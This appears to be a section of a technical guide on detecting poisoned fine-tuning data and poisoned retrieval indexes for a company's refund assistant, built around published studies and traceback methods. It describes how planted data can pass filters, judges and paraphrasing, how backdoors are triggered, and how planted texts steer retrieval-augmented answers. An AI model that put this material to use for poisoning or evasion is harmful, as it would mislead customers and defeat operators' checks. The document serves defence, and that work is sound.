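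Draganov and colleagues adapted this idea to ordinary instruction data, and their version did work between model families. They chose four arbitrary subjects: the United Kingdom, Catholicism, Ronald Reagan and Joseph Stalin. For each subject, they instructed a model to favour it, had the model write short answers to general requests, and filtered out answers that referred to the subject. The remaining answers look harmless. One in the pro-UK set describes an API as "A software intermediary."

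The researchers built the datasets from Alpaca, a public set of 52,000 examples, and fine-tuned four students on them: the open models OLMo-2-13B and Gemma-3-12B, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and its smaller version, GPT-4.1 Mini. They then asked each student 50 versions of a question such as "Name your favourite country" and counted how often it named the favoured subject. On average, the students did so 51% of the time, compared with 0.25% after training on clean versions of the data. The rate ranged from 92% for Gemma-3 when the subject was Reagan to 2% for OLMo-2 when it was Stalin.

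The paper lists eleven data-level defences. One is a control that removes 10% of the examples at random. In the "oracle" versions of the others, the defender has information no real team would have. For instance, the oracle judge receives a description of the attack and its subject.

| Defence | Students | Average share of answers naming the subject |
|---|---|---|
| None | All four | 51% |
| Random removal (control) | All four | 56% |
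| Word frequency, public reference set | All four | 52% |
| Word frequency, clean version of the same data (oracle) | All four | 53% |
| Judge without inside knowledge | All four | 53% |
| Judge told the method and subject (oracle) | All four | 48% |
| Paraphrasing | All four | 36% |
| None | GPT-4.1 Mini | 63% |
| Spectral signatures | GPT-4.1 Mini | 63% |
| SPECTRE | GPT-4.1 Mini | 58% |
| Isolation forest | GPT-4.1 Mini | 57% |
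| Activation clustering | GPT-4.1 Mini | 50% |
| Classifier trained on the actual poison (oracle) | GPT-4.1 Mini | 32% |

Random removal produced a higher score than no defence, so differences of about five points are probably noise. By that standard, telling the judge exactly what to look for made no clear difference. Paraphrasing reduced the effect but left most of it. In the pro-UK set, for example, it changed "Bin liners" to "Trash bags", and the students still favoured the UK. The trained classifier stopped the Stalin attack completely, so the paper's claim that the attack survives all eleven defences is a little too strong.

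The filters worked on other kinds of poisoned data. On a dataset with a conspicuous trigger word, the word-frequency filter and the judge each found every poisoned example. In another test, a fully informed judge removed all 1,035 examples whose wording encoded the answers to multiple-choice questions, and kept all 1,035 harmless ones. But on the Phantom Transfer data, neither the word-frequency filters nor the judges flagged more than 6% of examples, which is comparable to their false positive rate on clean data.

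However, the experiment put filters at a disadvantage. Except where the researchers say otherwise, every example in their datasets was poisoned, so the data left after filtering was still 100% poisoned. Methods that compare examples within a set had no clean examples to use for comparison. The judge had a further handicap, because the researchers had used the same model, GPT-5.1 Mini, to remove suspicious examples when they made the data. It was checking examples it had already passed in a similar test, and a different judge might have found more.

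Neither problem explains the weak results of paraphrasing. A backdoor version of the attack, in which mentioning Reagan led the model to favour Catholicism, also survived both paraphrasing and the oracle judge. It used 25,000 poisoned examples and 25,000 clean ones.

It is uncertain how far the result extends. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes subliminal learning to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest unchanged. Draganov and colleagues used LoRA for their open models, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how its service trains models. If Phantom Transfer works the same way as subliminal learning, fine-tuning all the weights might weaken it. Draganov and colleagues also tested only data with short answers, and didn't formally test whether human reviewers could spot the poison.

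### Count or percentage

Phantom Transfer also appears to contradict Souly and colleagues. When Draganov and colleagues mixed poisoned and clean examples, the attack's success followed the percentage of poisoned examples, not the number. Using 2,000 poisoned examples in a set of 5,000 had about the same effect as using 4,000 in a set of 10,000.

The most likely explanation is that the two attacks teach different kinds of behaviour. In a backdoor attack with a rare trigger, clean examples don't contain the trigger, so adding more of them does little to weaken the model's response to it. A general bias in favour of the UK doesn't depend on a trigger. Each poisoned answer slightly strengthens the bias and each clean answer may weaken it, so the outcome depends on the ratio of poisoned to clean answers. Neither team tested this explanation directly.

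Some of Souly and colleagues' own results are consistent with this. Training on clean data after the poisoned data weakened their backdoors, which suggests that clean data seemed to make no difference partly because it was mixed with the poison throughout training. They also left open whether other behaviours would follow the same rule.

The disagreement may also be smaller than it looks, because the evidence for the percentage rule is thin. It comes from one student model, one subject and two dataset sizes, whereas Souly and colleagues varied the amount of clean data a hundredfold. A useful experiment would add clean examples to the backdoor version of Phantom Transfer while keeping the number of poisoned examples fixed. If the attack's success rate held steady, the trigger would explain the difference, but if it fell, the more likely cause would be the faint signal in each poisoned example.

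Based on these two findings, the refund team needs different precautions for each kind of attack. Limiting each vendor to a small share of the training set should weaken an attack that depends on the percentage of poisoned examples. It would do little against a backdoor that needs fewer than 100 examples, since a single batch of 2,000 could contain many times that number.

### Can inspection certify a dataset?

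Phantom Transfer supports a more general argument that inspecting the content of a dataset can't certify that it is safe to train on:

1. An inspector who has only the content must decide from the text of the examples whether training on them will do harm.
2. Some harmful datasets consist of examples that an honest writer could have produced word for word.
3. A rule that rejects such an example because of its text must also reject the identical honest example. Checking examples one at a time therefore can't separate the two.
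4. Checking the set as a whole can reveal a pattern in many small choices, but the inspector needs to know which pattern matters or have a comparable clean set.
5. The harm also depends on the model. The same pro-UK data led GPT-4.1 Mini to name the UK in 46% of its answers and OLMo-2 in 10%.
6. A dataset can therefore pass inspection and still do harm.

Better detectors would not make it workable to inspect examples one at a time, because the third premise holds for any judge, however capable. They might, however, undermine the fourth premise. Draganov and colleagues trained a classifier on the actual poison to sort examples into five classes, one clean and four poisoned. The paper gives its accuracy as roughly 30% in one place and 40% in another, compared with 20% for guessing. The text therefore contains a signal, which is too faint to judge one example by but might be enough to judge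 thousands together. But the classifier learned from labelled poison, which defenders rarely have. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) finds that methods that estimate each example's effect on the trained model are not yet a reliable substitute.

Another objection, to the second premise, is that such datasets exist in the laboratory, but an attacker who needs a large share of the training data will seldom get it. This is a good reason not to suspect every vendor delivery, but it is less reassuring for a team that buys a complete fine-tuning set or has a single model write all its examples.

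Inspection is still useful, even though no check can prove that a dataset is clean. The same filters that failed against Phantom Transfer caught every poisoned example that had a conspicuous trigger, and an attacker who has to evade them has fewer options.

### What the source adds

A provenance record contains information that isn't in the text of the examples. In Phantom Transfer, the instruction to favour a subject appeared nowhere in the finished examples, but an accurate record of the generation run would have included it. A reviewer who found nothing wrong with thousands of short answers might spot that instruction within a minute. This is a strong reason for the refund team to store the full prompt with each of its 8,000 generated examples.

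Source labels also let a team combine evidence that is too weak to use on single examples. Suppose a detector flags 5% of harmless examples and only 8% of poisoned ones, so a single flag is very weak evidence of poisoning. In a harmless vendor batch of 2,000 examples, it would flag about 100, with a standard deviation of about 10 if the flags are independent. In a wholly poisoned batch, it would flag about 160, which is very unlikely to be chance. Without batch labels, those 60 extra flags would be hard to notice among the 2,500 or so that the detector raises across the full set. The excess shows the team which batch to investigate, though the cause could be a new writer with an unusual style rather than an attack.

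The team can then test the batch without identifying any bad example in it, by training one model with the batch and one without and comparing how they behave. If the batch is responsible, the team can remove all of it. Testing every batch this way would be expensive, so it makes sense mainly when something else has already raised suspicion.

Trusted data also helps. Draganov and colleagues found that mixing in clean examples can weaken their attack, but they point out that the defender needs enough clean data that it can trust. The refund team could use the 12,000 examples its own staff wrote. For the reasons above, inspecting the content of examples can't show that they are trustworthy, so the defender has to know who wrote them and how. Even that isn't a guarantee, because an honest vendor can unknowingly use a model that somebody else has tampered with.

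### Auditing the trained model

Some effects of poison are easier to see in the model than in the data. Draganov and colleagues audited student models trained on the pro-Reagan data by asking direct questions, such as what the model's favourite thing was. A second model judged the replies and flagged something suspicious in 100% of audits of the poisoned students, but also in 30% of audits of an unpoisoned one. It correctly identified the steering in only 0% to 60% of audits, depending on the student. A question about favourites is very close to the planted preference, so these results may overstate how well the method works.

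Petri, a tool in which one model questions another over several steps, barely distinguished the poisoned students from the clean one. Direct questions also mostly failed to detect backdoors. The judge never identified the backdoor, though it reported a problem in 80% of audits of the backdoored Gemma-3. For the other three students it reported a problem in only 0% to 20% of audits, compared with 10% for the clean model.

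A routine ability test might have given an earlier warning. The paper reports scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. GPT-4.1 Mini scored 23% to 36% after training on the poisoned data that Gemma-3 generated, and 56% after training on the clean version. A team with a known-good baseline model would notice a drop that large, though it could have many causes. The gap was much smaller with data that GPT-4.1 generated, with scores of 56% to 63% for the poisoned sets and 70% for the clean one.

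Other audits compare the model before and after fine-tuning. Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026), in *Localize-and-Detect*, do this without access to the weights. Their method finds the tasks on which the two models' next-word predictions differ most, then looks for biased content in the answers to those tasks. It doesn't need a trigger. On 216 models they had poisoned, detection improved as the attack became more effective. Clean models produced few false alarms. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) gives an AI agent the dataset as well as both models, and has it rate the risk. The agent can follow up a suspicious pattern in the data by prompting the model about it.

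*CANARY* (Parekh, 2026) compares the two models' internal activations and reports perfect detection when 1% of the fine-tuning examples are harmful, with no false alarms on harmless fine-tuning. Results this good in a single-author preprint need independent confirmation. Even if they hold up, they are for a 1% share, which in the refund assistant's training set would be 500 examples, twice as many as the attacker at the vendor planted.

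## Finding poisoned documents in a retrieval index

An attacker who poisons fine-tuning data has to plant examples, often dozens, and then wait for a training run. A planted chunk can determine an answer as soon as it enters a retrieval index, because the system searches the index for every question. One chunk among the refund assistant's 200,000 may be enough.

Defenders also have an advantage, because the prompt contains only a few retrieved chunks and a person can read them all. The team can remove a chunk, ask the question again and see within seconds whether the answer changes, whereas the same test on a fine-tuning example requires retraining the model. Much of the research on poisoned indexes therefore concerns traceback, which starts from a wrong output and looks for the data that caused it.

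### What a poisoned text has to do

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng et al., 2024) sets out two conditions that a planted text must meet to change the answer to a chosen question. The retrieval condition is that the text's embedding is close enough to the question's for the text to rank among the top k results. The generation condition is that the model gives the attacker's answer when the text is its only context. A text that works alone will probably also work alongside others, though a clean chunk retrieved with it may contradict it.

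Their experiments support both conditions. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, texts optimised only for retrieval filled almost every place in the results but produced the attacker's answer for 1% of questions. The retriever never returned texts optimised only to steer the model, and the attacker's answer appeared for 2% of questions.

In the main test, the attacker could not read the database or query the model. The test used 100 factual questions from each of three datasets, and the attacker planted five false texts per question in databases of 2.7 million to 8.8 million texts. With Google's PaLM 2 as the model, the system gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the questions from Natural Questions, 99% from HotpotQA (whose questions require combining several facts) and 91% from MS-MARCO (Bing queries).

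These rates come from a setup that favoured the attacker. For each question, the attacker had planted five texts and the system retrieved five, so on Natural Questions about 96% of the retrieved texts were false. Plausible false passages not adapted for retrieval did less well on two of the datasets, but they still succeeded for 57% to 100% of questions, so an honest mistake on a web page could do similar damage.

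Later studies reported both stronger and weaker results. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) limits the attacker to one planted text per question and reports better results than earlier attacks. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Who Taught the Lie?*, repeated the original attack on GPT-4o mini with a different retriever and got success rates of 96%, 98% and 86%. But Cui and Liu (2026), in *Needle-in-RAG*, found that GPT-4o mini gave a planted answer in 48% of attempts on Natural Questions and 32% on MS-MARCO. For the newer GPT-5 mini, the rates were 6% and 10%.

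The two results for GPT-4o mini differ so much that the retriever, the prompt and the definition of success probably matter as much as the model. GPT-5 mini mostly resisted by declining to answer, doing so in 93% of attempts on Natural Questions and 88% on MS-MARCO. A customer who asks about refunds and gets no answer hasn't been misled, but the attacker has still stopped the assistant from answering.

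### What to log

Traceback depends on records that the system makes when it answers, because the team can't recreate some of them later.

| Item | Why an investigator needs it |
|---|---|
| The question, as the retriever received it | Some systems reword questions before searching, and the customer's own words may retrieve different chunks |
| The retrieved chunks, their scores, and which ones went into the prompt | They limit the suspects to text that the model actually read |
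| The complete prompt | The team can hide parts of it and run the model again |
| The index version | A crawler may have replaced the bad chunk since then |
| The model version and settings | A different model may ignore the same chunk |
| The answer | The methods below need to know which claim to trace, except for one that looks for poison in advance |

If each prompt includes five chunks of 500 tokens, a log entry takes up roughly 10 kilobytes. At 5,000 answers a day, that comes to about 18 gigabytes a year. Privacy is a more serious constraint than storage, because customers' questions contain personal details that the company shouldn't keep indefinitely. But a customer who was told she had 60 days to return her dishwasher may bring it back on day 45 and only then learn that the answer was wrong. If the company deletes its logs after 30 days, it will no longer have the entry for that answer.

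### RAGForensics: judging each text against the wrong answer

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, describe RAGForensics, which starts with a question and a wrong answer that a user has reported. It then follows these steps:

1. Retrieve the top five texts for the question, using the system's own retriever.
2. Show each text to a language model, along with the question and the wrong answer. Ask whether the text tries to induce that answer, regardless of whether the answer is true.
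3. Set aside every text that the model flags, and search again without them.
4. Stop when the model has judged five texts harmless.

The repeated searches matter because an attacker may have planted more texts than fit in the first set of results. If the team deletes only the top five, planted texts in sixth and seventh place move up and produce the same wrong answer.

Tests of RAGForensics used the three datasets from *PoisonedRAG* and three attacks, with 50 successful cases of each attack per dataset. RAGForensics missed 0% to 3.2% of the planted texts and wrongly flagged 0.4% to 2.7% of the harmless ones. In these tests, GPT-4o mini answered the questions, wrote the false texts for two of the attacks, and judged the texts. With two other models as judges, the highest error rates were 7.6% missed and 5.0% wrongly flagged.

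False alarms are less of a problem here than in a scan of a whole fine-tuning set, where poisoned examples are rare. In these tests, the reported answer had already narrowed the search. About half of the texts given to the judge were planted, so nearly everything it flagged was poisoned.

RAGForensics' developers ran the comparisons with other methods, which they had to adapt because none had been built for this task. The best alternative, asking the model which texts it had used, missed 17% to 33% of the texts from the two PoisonedRAG attacks but was about as accurate as RAGForensics against planted instructions.

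*Who Taught the Lie?*, from largely the same team, reports that RAGForensics fails when an attacker disguises the connection between the text and the answer. The paper's replacement method, RAGOrigin, feeds the ranked texts to the model in batches until half of the batches no longer reproduce the wrong answer. It then gives each text three scores: how close its embedding is to the question's, how well the text helps a small model predict the question, and how probable the text alone makes the wrong answer. It puts the scores on a common scale, averages them, and splits the texts into high-scoring and low-scoring groups. This split produces a suspect group even if nobody planted anything, so investigators need a separate reason to believe that an attack took place.

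Deleting the flagged texts doesn't guarantee a correct answer. In the RAGForensics tests, deletion eliminated the attacker's answer on two datasets and left it in place for 6% to 12% of questions on HotpotQA, but the cleaned systems answered only 40% to 84% of the questions correctly. Adding a correct text for each question, with a tag the model was told to trust above everything else, raised this to between 96% and 100%. Somebody has to know the right answer to write that text, and the import program would have to strip the tag from all other documents so that an attacker couldn't use it too.

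### RAGCharacter: narrowing the blame to a phrase

If someone inserts one false sentence into a genuine dishwasher manual, deleting the whole chunk also deletes the loading instructions around it. Cui and Liu's method, RAGCharacter, looks for the exact characters responsible. While the system is running normally, it logs the retrieved chunks with their scores, the full prompt, the answer, and the position of each chunk in the prompt. After a suspicious answer, it hides parts of the logged prompt and reruns the model:

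1. Find the highest-ranked chunk that contains the wrong answer, hide the matching words, and rerun the model. If the wrong answer disappears, stop.
2. Otherwise, hide up to five chunks, one at a time, and choose the one whose absence weakens the wrong answer most.
3. Within that chunk, hide up to five sentences and then up to 12 shorter phrases, again one at a time.
4. Halve the best phrase repeatedly, up to six times, keeping the part that matters.
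5. If the model still gives a suspicious answer with that part hidden, start again, for up to three rounds.

An easy case takes one extra run of the model. A hard one can take more than 20 per round.

Rerunning the model helps because a text can mention or support a wrong answer without causing it. In Cui and Liu's example, the system retrieves three passages for a question about the capital of Australia. The first correctly names Canberra, the second says that Sydney is the largest city but not the capital, and the third, a planted note, says that the capital is Sydney. The model answers "Sydney". A search for that word finds the second passage first, although that passage is true. The method hides each passage in turn and reruns the model, which shows that the answer depends on the planted note.

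The researchers tested RAGCharacter on Natural Questions and MS-MARCO with five attacks and six models. They scored it with F1, which combines the share of marked characters that were planted with the share of planted characters that were marked, and has a maximum of 1. Average scores for the five attacks ranged from 0.86 to 0.98 on Natural Questions and from 0.69 to 0.96 on MS-MARCO. At most 13% of the marked characters on Natural Questions and 23% on MS-MARCO had not been planted. The paper calls this share the false positive rate.

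On the same measure, RAGForensics scored between 0.03 and 0.14 on Natural Questions. Low scores were almost inevitable because it flags entire chunks. Cui and Liu also built a version of RAGForensics that extracts a phrase. On four open models, it scored 0.36 to 0.72, compared with 0.85 to 0.98 for RAGCharacter. This comparison is fairer, but Cui and Liu wrote both programs.

The test also suits RAGCharacter because it counts a case as traceable when the model's answer matches a planted one, and the method uses the words of that answer to decide where to look. Cui and Liu acknowledge that this may favour attacks that state the false answer outright. The wording "You have until the second month after delivery is up" would be harder to find than "60 days". Cui and Liu also did not test whether the fix lasts once the team edits the chunk and rebuilds the index, which changes the chunk's embedding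 and perhaps its rank.

### TRACE: looking for poison before anyone complains

RAGForensics and RAGCharacter run only after a suspicious answer appears. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents TRACE, which examines the retrieved texts before the model answers. TRACE assumes that an attacker has planted several texts with the same false answer, so the same influential words should recur across them.

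To measure influence, TRACE calculates how strongly a small change to each token's embedding would affect the probability of a given output:

influence(xᵢ) = ‖∇ log P(y | x)‖

Here x is the text, xᵢ is the embedding of one token, y is the output, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to xᵢ. The calculation requires the model's weights, so a company that uses a commercial model through an online service can't run it on that model.

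In the first phase, y is the phrase "Yes, the answer is:". TRACE finds the five most influential tokens in each retrieved text, leaving out punctuation, common words and words from the question. It joins neighbouring tokens into phrases and keeps those that occur in enough of the texts. In the second phase, each of these phrases becomes y. If tokens from the phrase are again among the most influential in enough of the texts, TRACE raises an alert and reports those tokens, which often reveal the attacker's answer.

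The researchers tested TRACE on six open models, using the three datasets and the attack from *PoisonedRAG*. With thresholds chosen for sensitivity, it detected more than 90% of attacks for nearly all the models. With stricter thresholds, false alarms fell below 10%. Because these figures come from different settings, they don't show the detection and false alarm rates at any one setting. The table shows results for three of the models at a compromise setting.

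| Planted texts among those retrieved | Attacks detected | False alarms on clean results of the same size |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 88% | 13% |
| 5 of 10 | 99% | 58% |
| 5 of 20 | 99% | 85% |
| 3 of 5 | 23% | 13% |
| 1 of 5 | 10% | 13% |

When only one of the five retrieved texts was planted, an alert was no more likely than on clean results. Looser thresholds raised detection in that case to 68%, but they would also produce more false alarms. The thresholds are fixed counts, so a team that retrieves more texts has to choose new thresholds.

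Chen and colleagues compared TRACE with their own version of RAGForensics, which used small open models as judges in place of GPT-4o mini. TRACE detected 95% to 100% of attacks and took 1 to 9 seconds per question, depending on the model. RAGForensics detected 85% to 99% and took 5 to 17 seconds. Chen and colleagues ran TRACE at its sensitive setting and did not compare false alarms. TRACE has to run on every question, while RAGForensics runs only after a complaint, so RAGForensics could easily use less computing time overall.

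The researchers warn that false alerts will outnumber real ones when attacks are rare. If one question in 1,000 retrieves five planted texts, 100,000 questions at the compromise setting would produce about 88 correct alerts and 13,000 false ones, so only about one alert in 150 would be real. They recommend using TRACE to select cases for closer examination, not to block answers automatically.

### From a complaint to an account

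Suppose a customer complains that the refund assistant gave her 60 days to return a dishwasher. An employee first checks the current policy and confirms that the answer is wrong. The log entry lists the five chunks in the prompt, two of which mention 60 days.

The team loads the index version from the log entry and runs RAGForensics. The judge flags both chunks, and the repeated search finds a third that had ranked sixth. When the team reruns the logged prompt, hiding either of the first two chunks alone doesn't change the answer, but hiding both changes it to 30 days. One sentence in each chunk is responsible, and the rest is ordinary advice about loading the machine.

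The lineage records show that all three chunks come from revision 3 of a dishwasher manual, which repeats the sentence in several places. Revision 2 doesn't contain it. According to the upload log, a supplier's account added revision 3 on 2 March. If the import program had recorded only "product manuals" as the source, the team would have to search every manual for the sentence.

The company then runs two forward queries. The first finds the four other manuals that the account uploaded, which a reviewer can read in an afternoon. The second finds 41 earlier conversations whose prompts included at least one of the three chunks, so the company can check those answers and contact the customers it misled.

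The trail leads to an account but doesn't show who used it or why. Someone may have stolen the supplier's password. Or it may be an ordinary error: the supplier may give 60 days to customers who buy from it directly, and an employee there may have copied the sentence into the manual without realising that it would apply to other shops' customers. The team should remove the sentence either way, but only an attack would be a reason to suspend the account.

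### Hard cases

#### Several planted texts that agree

RAGForensics works well even when many planted texts agree, because it judges each text separately. Its error rates stayed about the same when the researchers raised the number of planted texts per question from 5 to 40. Hiding texts one at a time works less well. If five chunks each say 60 days and any one of them is enough to produce that answer, hiding one leaves four that still produce it. RAGCharacter, which stops after three rounds by default, could stop before it had hidden them all. Duplicated training examples cause the same problem.

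Retrieving more texts so that clean ones outnumber the planted ones is also unreliable. Zhang, Liu and colleagues repeated successful PoisonedRAG attacks with the system retrieving 50 texts instead of 5, and 56% to 84% still worked, depending on the dataset and the version of the attack.

#### A true text that contradicts the majority

If the company has just published its 30-day refund policy and four planted pages list 60 days, any method that treats disagreement as suspicious will flag the only correct page. TRACE has a related weakness, because it can't distinguish honest agreement from planted agreement. Chen and colleagues tested it with three models on 17 sets of genuine texts, each with at least three texts supporting the correct answer, and it raised false alarms in 39% of the tests. A well-kept refund index, in which every help page lists 30 days, could therefore trigger a false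 alarm.

RAGForensics does not favor the majority, but it relies on the complaint being right. Its judge is instructed to ignore whether the answer is true, so if a customer reports the correct 30-day answer as wrong, the judge should flag every chunk that supports it, including the official policy. If a team deleted flagged chunks automatically, anyone with a feedback button could remove correct information from the index, so an employee has to confirm the error before the traceback begins.

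#### An honest error

A forum volunteer who wrongly believes that the warranty covers water damage can write a page that meets both of Zou and colleagues' conditions. RAGForensics would label her page poisoned, because its labels depend only on the text's effect. The same is true of an honest entry that has gone out of date. Labeling such texts "responsible" for the wrong answer would be more accurate, and would make a team less likely to accuse the volunteer of an attack.

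RAGForensics includes a test for errors that didn't come from the index. After removing the flagged texts, the developers ask the question again, and if the same wrong answer comes back, they conclude that no attack caused it. This conclusion is too strong for a system that gets data from both fine-tuning and an index. The refund assistant could have a planted chunk in its index and have learned the same 60-day figure in fine-tuning, so it would still give that answer after the poisoned chunk was removed.

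#### Poison that appears for few questions

An attacker might plant a text that the system retrieves only for questions about returning one model of freezer. Until somebody asks such a question, the text won't appear in the logs, and a method that starts from complaints has nothing to trace. The company could run TRACE on invented questions about each product, but TRACE is weak against a single planted text.

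A simpler precaution is to ask the same refund question about every product in the catalogue and check any product whose answer gives a different refund period. This works because the company knows the answer should be the same for every product. It would not help with a question such as which detergent to use, because the right answer varies by product.

Some attackers may want the system to give random wrong answers rather than a particular false one. RAGForensics can't trace these answers because the wrong answer no longer identifies the texts that caused it.

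### Who can write to the index

Restricting retrieval by write permissions can keep a poisoned chunk from reaching the model at all, without relying on text analysis to decide whether the chunk looks responsible for an answer. If refund answers may draw only on policy pages that four employees can edit, a planted support ticket won't be retrieved, however well it is written. The search must apply this restriction before it ranks the chunks, because a planted ticket could otherwise take one of the five places in the results and push out the correct policy.

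The restriction would leave the assistant unable to answer questions whose answers appear only in old tickets or supplier manuals. The company could apply the strict rule only to subjects where a mistake costs money, such as refunds and warranties. For other subjects, it could limit outsiders' text to one chunk per prompt, which would stop an attacker from filling all five places but would not stop attacks that need only a single text.

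There is little evidence on how well permissions work. Zou and colleagues assume that the attacker can already add texts, for instance by editing Wikipedia, running a malicious website or working inside the company. Cui and Liu also assume write access, so neither study can measure how many attacks permissions would have prevented. The nearest evidence is an estimate by Carlini and colleagues that holding back Wikipedia snapshots for a day would let editors catch most malicious edits. That estimate concerns a review period for an open encyclopaedia, and a company's permissions might work better or worse.

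Permissions also fail when the attacker has a trusted account, but source records can still help. Suppose RAGForensics flags 12 chunks over a month of complaints, and nine of them come from an account that supplied 0.2% of the index. If flags were proportional to each account's share of the index, the expected number from that account would be 0.024. The concentration justifies reading everything the account has uploaded, including chunks that no customer's question has yet retrieved. It could still have an innocent explanation, because a supplier that writes most of the dishwasher manuals will appear in most of the complaints about dishwashers.

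To be useful, each chunk's record must identify the account that added the chunk, and that account must not be able to change the record. Many pipelines lose this information at import, when a single service account copies documents from a shared folder into the index, so every chunk appears to come from the import program. The program can prevent this by copying the original uploader's name and the upload time into each chunk's record, alongside the hashes used to detect later changes to the chunk.

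## Finding stale data

The 60-day refund answer may not come from an attacker. The company once gave 60 days, and the old figure can survive wherever somebody copied it. The copied text has a genuine source and a trusted uploader, so write permissions don't keep it out. Its hash also still matches, because the copy hasn't changed.

An old refund policy can persist in several ways:

- The company edited its policy page, but the index still holds the chunk from the earlier text.
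- The company published the new policy as a separate page, and the index holds both.
- The company deleted an old help page, but its text survives in a PDF, a backup or a store of saved answers.
- The index holds the current policy, but its embedding comes from an older embedding model than the one that now embeds customers' questions.
- The fine-tuning set contains answers that were right under the old policy, so the model learned the old figure.

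Fetching the policy page again fixes the outdated chunk, but not a separate old page that nobody has edited or a PDF whose original is gone. Current text with an outdated embedding only loosely fits the definition of stale data. It belongs here because the customer can still get an old answer.

### How much of an index is out of date

Most retrieval systems copy their sources on a schedule. Cho and Garcia-Molina (2000), in *Synchronizing a Database to Improve Freshness*, worked out how much of such a copy is stale on average. They assumed that each page changes at random, at an average rate of λ times a day. The chance that a page is still the same t days after the last copy is then e^(−λt). Averaging this over the T days between copies gives the share that is fresh, and the rest is stale:

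average stale share = 1 − (1 − e^(−λT)) / (λT)

If a page changes once every 30 days on average and the program copies it weekly, λT is 7/30, or about 0.233, and the stale share is about 11%. The table gives the result for other rates.

| Average time between changes | Daily copy | Weekly copy | Copy every 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 7% | 37% | 77% |
| 30 days | 2% | 11% | 37% |
| 365 days | 0.1% | 1% | 4% |

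When λT is small, the stale share is roughly λT/2, so copying twice as often halves it. To keep 80% of the pages fresh, a team has to copy them about twice as often as they change.

The team can estimate λ from its own crawls, but a weekly visit shows only whether a page changed, not how many times. If a share x of visits made T days apart find a change, the estimate λ = −ln(1 − x)/T accounts for multiple changes between visits. When 21% of weekly visits find a change, this formula gives one change every 30 days, whereas counting each of those visits as a single change gives one every 33 days.

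Cho and Garcia-Molina tested the assumption that pages change at random by copying about 720,000 pages from 270 popular websites every day for four months in 1999. Among pages that changed every ten days on average, the gaps between changes closely matched the prediction. They acknowledge that pages with a regular update schedule may not fit. Company policies often follow such a schedule. If a policy changes on the first of every month, a copy made on the second of each month is stale for one day in 30, while a copy made on the last day is stale for 29, but the formula estimates that both are stale 37% of the time.

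A web page can change without making answers saved from it wrong. Mansoor, Ahmad and Yoon (2026), in *Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs*, estimated how quickly pages change by hashing their main text at intervals of up to a week. Pages about corporate and policy facts had a half-life (the time in which half of them change) of 16 days. If these pages were copied weekly, about 14% of the copies would be stale on average. Pages about history and definitions had a half-life of only 22 days, even though historical facts don't change that fast. A language model reviewed 396 cases in which a page's hash had changed within a day and judged that only 34.3% of the changes would have made a saved answer wrong. The rest included changes to rotating banners and view counters.

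Cho and Garcia-Molina show that when a program can make only a limited number of copies, visiting every page equally often keeps the collection fresher than favoring pages that change often. In one example, five pages change between one and five times a day, and the program can make five copies a day. The best plan never copies the page that changes five times, because each copy would be out of date within hours. This plan treats all pages as equally important, but a refund policy matters more than a page of daily offers, so the refund team should weight each page by how much harm a mistake would do.

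The formula also covers only pages that are already in the index. *LENS* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when new pages arrive. It indexed 5,416 Wikipedia articles, let the collection grow to 10,808, and asked 125 questions that came with the new articles. A system that combined keyword and embedding search gave the exact answer to 13.6% of the questions with the old index and 42.4% with an updated one. The gap was almost inevitable, because the old index lacked most of the articles that the questions required. By the definitions used for the refund assistant, those articles are missing data rather than superseded data. *LENS* presents the result as an argument for its own method, which searches the raw documents without an index and lost only 2.4 points. But its keyword index for 21,424 articles took four seconds to build, so a team with a collection of that size could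 simply rebuild the keyword index after every change.

### Why search can't tell which version is current

Suppose the index holds two refund policy pages that are identical except that one lets customers return an appliance within 60 days and the other within 30 days. A customer asks how long she has to return her dishwasher. Her question contains neither figure, and an embedding mainly represents a text's topic, which is the same for both pages, so incidental differences in wording decide which page ranks first. Adding "current" to the question doesn't help, since the old page may well begin with "Our current refund policy".

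Similarity is no better at finding the pages that a new one replaces. Yadav (2026), in *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory*, compared pairs of short statements and found an average cosine similarity of 0.812 when the second contradicted the first and 0.800 when it restated the first. Changing a port number from 8000 to 8080 alters a sentence less than rewording it does. A program that replaced old text whenever the similarity passed some threshold would therefore confuse updates with restatements. The test used only 22 contradictions, 32 restatements and one embedding model, but the explanation should hold for other models.

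*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026), a preprint, measures how often search returns an outdated version of a fact. It uses 892 facts from Wikidata that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as which team an athlete plays for. Murshed wrote each version as a short statement and stored its year separately. Each question asked for the current value of one fact. Murshed tuned the methods on 424 of the facts and reported results on the other 468. Plain embedding search ranked an outdated statement first for 53% of the questions, which is about what random choice would give, since most facts had two versions in the store.

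Sorting the two nearest statements by date put the current one first for 93% of the questions. But a retrieval system usually gives the model several passages, so Murshed also passed the top five to two language models and checked their answers.

| | Plain search | Sorted by date | Only the latest version kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current statement ranked first | 46% | 93% | 97% |
| Old and current versions both in the top five | 97% | 97% | 0% |
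| Correct answers from Qwen 2.5 14B | 56% | 33% | 98% |
| Correct answers from GLM-4.6 | 61% | 68% | 97% |
| Correct answers from Qwen, with years shown | 96% | 96% | 98% |
| Correct answers from GLM, with years shown | 96% | 94% | 97% |

Sorting by date moves the old statement down the list without removing it, so the model still reads both the old and new statements. With Qwen, sorting by date scored 23 points worse than plain search. Qwen's errors depended heavily on the position of the passages, and when Murshed reversed their order, sorting by date scored 14 points better than plain search.

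Another comparison isolates the effect of leaving outdated versions in the store. Two methods ranked the same statement first for all 468 questions, but only one had removed the outdated versions. Qwen answered 98% of the questions correctly with that method and 33% with the other. Checking only whether the right chunk ranks first would have missed this difference.

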